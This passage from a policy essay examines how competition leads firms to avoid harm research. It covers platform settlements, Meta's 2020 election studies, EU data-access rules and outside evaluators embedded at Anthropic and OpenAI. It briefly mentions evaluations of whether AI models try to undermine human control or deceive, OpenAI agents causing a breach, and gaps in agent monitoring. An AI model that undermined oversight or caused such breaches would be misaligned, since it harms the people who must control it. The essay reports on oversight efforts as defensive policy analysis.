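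Capture can also mean weaker rules. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* reports that President Trump cancelled a stricter order on AI in 2026, saying it could have hurt American competitiveness, and signed a narrower one just over a week later. According to an unnamed source, David Sacks, who had left the White House but still advised it, got the testing period before release cut to 30 days and kept the arrangement voluntary. The order states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing. A company that wanted to keep skipping harm research would have welcomed these changes, but one source's account doesn't prove capture, and Sacks may sincerely think licensing would be harmful.

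Part of Meta's settlement with the states depends on rivals accepting similar limits, so Meta is paying to have rules imposed on others. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, calls this a bounty and knows of no precedent. TikTok then made its own deal with Alabama, on weaker terms. TikTok pays the state $116.2 million now and another $183.8 million if enough other states settle with the company.

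A firm in a multipolar trap would want to bind its rivals, so Meta's offer isn't suspicious in itself. But state officials now earn money by spreading a rule that one competitor negotiated, and TikTok has given them a reason to spread a different one. Keller objects that the public had no real chance to examine either deal. Bansal and Hendrix report that Meta's auditor can see the company's raw data and internal documents, but its recommendations aren't binding and its reports will apparently stay confidential. Both settlements mostly require mitigation, so lawmakers who want harm research will have to ask for it openly.

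Thresholds protect small companies from costs they can't afford, but they can also restore the trap. If a law makes Alder do the research and exempts Birch, Alder earns 3.5 and Birch earns 11.5, and Alder can no longer respond by skipping the research. The exemption does little damage while Birch is tiny, but the law should cover Birch once it has grown enough to take Alder's users. For AI, revenue is also a poor measure of danger, since a company with few customers can release a powerful model.

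A better way to help small firms is to let them share the research. American chemical law allows companies that must test the same substance to run one set of tests and divide the cost. Alder and Birch could share a sleep study, and a start-up could join for a small fee. The regulator would also have one study to inspect instead of twenty.

Companies sometimes threaten to leave a country that regulates them. Whether the threat works depends on what the rule covers. The EU's two laws apply to anyone who serves users or sells AI models in the EU, so Alder couldn't escape the Digital Services Act by moving its office to Singapore. It would have to give up its teenage users in Europe. A rule on how companies develop a product is easier to avoid, because a laboratory can do the work in another country.

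After 1962, drug companies sold some new drugs abroad but not in the United States, though they kept running trials for the FDA because no other country's patients spent as much on medicine. The pharmacologist William Wardell found that between 1962 and 1971, nearly four times as many new drugs were available only in Britain as only in the United States. American law banned the export of unapproved drugs until 1986, so some companies built factories abroad to supply countries that had approved them.

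## Research done by outsiders

Rules that make Alder study its own app leave the research to the people with the most to lose from a bad result. A university could instead study both apps and publish what it found. Alder and Birch would then save no money or time by refusing to do the research, and parents would hear about the lost sleep whether or not either company wanted to know.

The university would need the apps' data, money, freedom to publish and protection from lawsuits. A company that controls any of these can influence the result without falsifying anything. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose volunteers had installed a browser extension that collected the political ads they saw. Facebook cited its privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, but an official there replied that the agreement did not require this. In 2024 Meta closed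 CrowdTangle, a tool that outsiders had used to follow how posts spread. X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 after the group reported on hate speech there. A judge dismissed the case, concluding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech, but a smaller group might have given up before the ruling.

### The Meta election studies

In 2020 Meta agreed to let outsiders study how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's US election. Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the outside team and chose 15 more academics, who worked with Meta's researchers. Clegg writes in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* that the researchers registered their plans in advance so that nobody could hide an unwelcome result.

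The first papers appeared in July 2023. In three experiments, each with about 23,000 Facebook users who had agreed to take part, the researchers changed people's feeds for three months around the election and surveyed them about politics.

| Change to the feed | What people saw or knew | Effect on polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first, without the ranking algorithm | More political and untrustworthy content | None detected |
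| No reshared posts | Less political news, and people knew less about the news | None detected |
| About a third less content from like-minded sources | Less uncivil language | None detected |

A fourth paper found that conservatives and liberals saw largely different political news stories on Facebook. In a later paper from the project, Hunt Allcott and colleagues reported that people who left Facebook for the six weeks before the election felt slightly better, by 0.06 standard deviations, than people who left for only one week. Meta had begun studying much the same question in Project Mercury but abandoned it. The outside researchers completed their study, though their participants, like Mercury's, knew that they had quit Facebook.

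Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin, watched more than 500 hours of the project's meetings as its independent observer. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, he explained who had controlled what:

| Matter | Who controlled it |
|---|---|
| Research design, analysis and wording of the papers | The outside academics |
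| Money | Meta paid for the studies, but the academics took no pay from it |
| Raw data on individual users | Meta, whose staff ran the analyses while academics checked the code |
| Limits on the research for privacy or legal reasons | Meta |
| Experiments with features that Facebook didn't already have | Meta, which refused them |
| Order of the papers | Both, with Meta guiding the choice |

Michael Wagner judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy but didn't consider the project a model for others, because the academics had "independence by permission." One team asked for data on who followed whom, and Meta refused. After a journal had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that providing such data would have been possible and that another team was already using a version of it. This may have been a misunderstanding, but former employees had told Wagner that Meta's researchers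 would answer a precise question truthfully and were unlikely to volunteer anything more.

The order of the papers also helped Meta. Its researchers recommended finishing the feed experiments first, and had told Michael Wagner that these were the least likely to find large effects. There was also an innocent reason to start with them, since they were the quickest to analyse. The first headlines suggested that Facebook wasn't to blame for polarization. Clegg wrote that there was little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms "alone" caused harmful polarization. The journal *Science* objected to his interpretation, and Wagner agreed, pointing out that no serious researcher thought social media was the only cause.

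Meta could also change its product during the experiments. In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Meta had introduced emergency measures around the election, which reduced the untrustworthy news that its ranking algorithm showed. The first experiment therefore compared a chronological feed with an algorithm that was temporarily better than usual. Three months is also a short time in which to change anyone's politics, especially during a bitter campaign. The studies are good evidence that those changes to the feed had little effect in those months, but they are only weak evidence that using Facebook for years had no effect.

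### A right to data in Europe

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to data, so they don't have to rely on a platform's goodwill. It covers the same very large platforms and search engines that must assess their own risks. Researchers, including those at nonprofits, can ask a platform directly for data that is already public, such as posts and view counts. For private data they have to go through a regulator, under detailed rules that the European Commission adopted in July 2025 and that took effect on October 29 of that year:

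1. Researchers apply, usually to the regulator in the country where the platform has its EU headquarters, which is often Ireland. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and promise to publish their results free of charge.
2. The regulator has 80 working days to decide whether to send the platform a formal request.
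3. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue only that it doesn't have the data, or that access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets, and it has to propose an alternative.
4. The regulator decides within another 15 days.

The procedure fixes some of what went wrong in the election project. Platforms have to publish an overview of the data they hold, so researchers depend less on employees to tell them what exists. Under the rules, researchers may also request the results of tests on new features. If Alder were large enough for the law to cover it, a university could ask for the results of its tests of automatic playback, even if Alder had measured only viewing time.

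But the process is slow. A researcher who applied on the first day could have waited until late February 2026 just for the regulator's decision. Article 40 also gives researchers data without letting them change anyone's feed, so experiments like those of 2020, which are much better at separating cause from coincidence, still need the platform's consent.

Enforcement began with public data. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made their procedures for requesting data so burdensome that researchers often received partial or unreliable data. In December it fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Act, including obstructing researchers, partly through terms of service that banned them from collecting public data themselves. X challenged the fine in court. The fine shows that the right to access data has some force, but researchers whom a platform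 turns away may still wait years for a ruling, and the feature they wanted to study may be gone by then.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Article 40 is little help to outsiders who want to test an AI model that a company hasn't released. They need the company's permission. In September 2026, Amodei pledged "employee-like access" for a team of outside evaluators, which is more access than outsiders usually get, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman then made a similar promise for OpenAI.

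Anthropic announced on October 15 that six employees of METR, the nonprofit evaluator, had begun to have access to its internal AI tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it shows evaluators the evidence and lets them report their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the six have company equipment and a place to work. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can require redactions to METR's reports but can't veto them.

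OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16. Two of them published their terms in some detail, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risk assessments, with employee-like access | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether anyone would notice | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour |
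| Length of pilot | None announced | Four months | Six weeks |
| Publication | Its own reports, with no company veto | Two reports | One report, under its own editorial control |
| What the company can keep out | Some sensitive information | Confidential information, and anything learned only from staff unless OpenAI confirms it | Non-public information, and every result on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

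METR will also look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. The fourth organisation, Goodfire, will examine what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. He is pleased with OpenAI's choice of partners but doesn't think the programme keeps Altman's promise. Transluce itself wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's.

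In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo Research has to involve OpenAI before it has a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list, which might well discourage a worried engineer from contacting it. OpenAI replied that evaluations of this kind have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the groups.

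Some of the restrictions are sensible. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes the principles that OpenAI published in September, which include giving a company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. Without that time, a report on a security hole would help hackers. The ban on publishing results about internal models is harder to defend, since OpenAI's own agents caused the Hugging Face breach before any release. Transluce can at least give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

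### What METR found at Anthropic, and what it couldn't show

On November 5, METR published its first large report from inside Anthropic, on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Such a speedup is a danger sign because safety work may not keep pace. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the project from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews with staff and studied internal data. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them.

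METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's conclusions about risk, which makes the evidence much harder for readers to assess. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could accelerate other AI developers. The redacted material included estimates of progress in algorithms and details of what was holding research back. METR published one estimate from benchmark scores, which put progress at 1.9 times its earlier rate, but other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

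Anthropic's reason is plausible. A careful account of how AI speeds up a laboratory would also show rivals how to do the same, and publishing it could make the race faster. Ding's laboratories stayed silent about dangers for a related reason, because rivals could tell from a warning who was ahead. An outside evaluator helps because it can read the evidence and publish only the conclusion, but readers then have to trust the evaluator. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

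The outsiders still told the public something it wouldn't otherwise have known. According to Brinsa, Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace, but the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below a doubling and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The publication of that finding suggests that Anthropic could not block bad news.

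METR was to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic withdrew the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Gan had to assume a figure for this split in his model of the race. Outsiders still don't know the real figure, which may be the most useful single number for judging whether competition is squeezing out safety research.

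Later reports may show more, because METR had started this work two months before Anthropic announced employee-like access, and Anthropic could redact anything non-public. Heavy redaction isn't inevitable. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) noted that no company had removed anything important to its conclusions, except where the report said so.

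Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the public needs the evidence itself. An accountant can check a company's books against settled rules, but nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control. An evaluator's verdict therefore depends heavily on judgment, and other scientists can't improve on that judgment unless they can see its basis.

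### Who pays

The simplest arrangement is for the company to pay the outside researchers, as it pays its accountants, but it can then hire someone more agreeable the next year. Esther Duflo and colleagues studied this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random half of the factories in the experiment, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and their factories then polluted less. The experiment shows that an auditor whom the company picks and pays can be nearly useless, but it changed several things at once, so it can't isolate the effect of who paid.

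METR and Transluce take no payment for their work inside the companies, though Anthropic gave METR free use of its models and OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs. Donations can replace fees, but they don't remove every tie to the companies. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and share a building with some of them. One member of the team that assessed Anthropic had turned down a job offer from the company. METR disclosed this and had a colleague review that person's work.

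Public money frees researchers from relying on companies and donors for funding, but leaves them dependent on politicians. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, is government-funded but has still relied on companies for access to models before release. In the election project, the outside academics could afford to refuse Meta's money because their universities had resources. Michael Wagner pointed out that scholars in many other countries couldn't have done the same.

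A levy makes the industry pay for research without letting any company choose the researcher. Since April 2025, British gambling companies have had to pay between 0.1 and 1.1 percent of what they keep after paying out winnings, and a fifth of the money goes to research through a public funding agency. Before that, they made voluntary donations. The five invented betting apps would each prefer that nobody studied addiction, but a levy would make them pay for the study. A levy of 0.1 percent on Meta's 2025 revenue alone would have raised about $200 million.

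The Health Effects Institute, founded in 1980, is an older American version for cars. It studies air pollution and gets about half its core money from the Environmental Protection Agency and half from makers of vehicles and engines, but its scientists answer to neither side. When industry questioned an influential Harvard study that linked fine particles to early death, the institute had independent scientists reanalyse the data. Both sides had funded this work before they knew how it would turn out, and in 2000 the reanalysis confirmed the study's main result.

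### Access that a company can withdraw

Free research doesn't free Alder and Birch from the trap if each can refuse to take part. Suppose a university pays the whole cost of studying both apps. An app that lets the researchers in while its rival doesn't still loses $3 million of business because of bad publicity, and each app that stays closed still costs both of them $1.5 million later. In millions of dollars a year, with Alder's profit first:

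| | Birch opens | Birch refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Alder opens | 10, 10 | 5.5, 11.5 |
| Alder refuses | 11.5, 5.5 | 7, 7 |

If outsiders need a firm's invitation to do research, firms face the same trap over whether to allow it. Alder gains 1.5 by refusing, whatever Birch does. That is less than the 3.5 it gained by skipping its own study, but refusing is still the dominant strategy, and both apps end up with 7 instead of 10. A levy wouldn't change this, since Alder would owe it whether or not it allowed the research.

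A company that can withdraw access later has a further advantage, because it can wait to see how the research is going. Suppose 100 outside studies begin, 50 of them would find harm, and companies stop 20 of those 50 before publication. That leaves 50 reassuring studies and 30 worrying ones, so about 63 percent of the published results are reassuring instead of 50 percent. The published research would then understate how often studies find harm, even if every published study were honest.

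Evaluators know that they may need to be invited back. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access, but it disclosed them anyway. Gyges argues that comparing METR to a bank supervisor is misleading because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges is right about authority, since a bank can't ask its supervisor to leave and the supervisor can order it to make changes. But METR's findings at Anthropic, and the security gaps it helped find in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents, show that an evaluator without any authority can still learn and publish a good deal.

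On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that, according to Apollo Research, OpenAI had narrowed its AI safety pilot. Researchers at Nightingale said the limits might prevent a definite finding. Apollo Research can tell the public about the limits, so a firm that narrows a pilot faces embarrassment that a rival avoids by admitting no outside researchers.

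Competition has helped a little. Altman made his promise after Anthropic made its own, but OpenAI's first agreements were narrower than he had promised.

A legal duty to give researchers access would be easier to enforce than a duty to do research. Nobody outside Birch can see that it skipped a study, but researchers know when Birch has refused them access, and they can complain. Alder can be fined at most $3 million under the Digital Services Act. That was too little to make it study its own app, but it is twice what Alder gains by refusing the university access.
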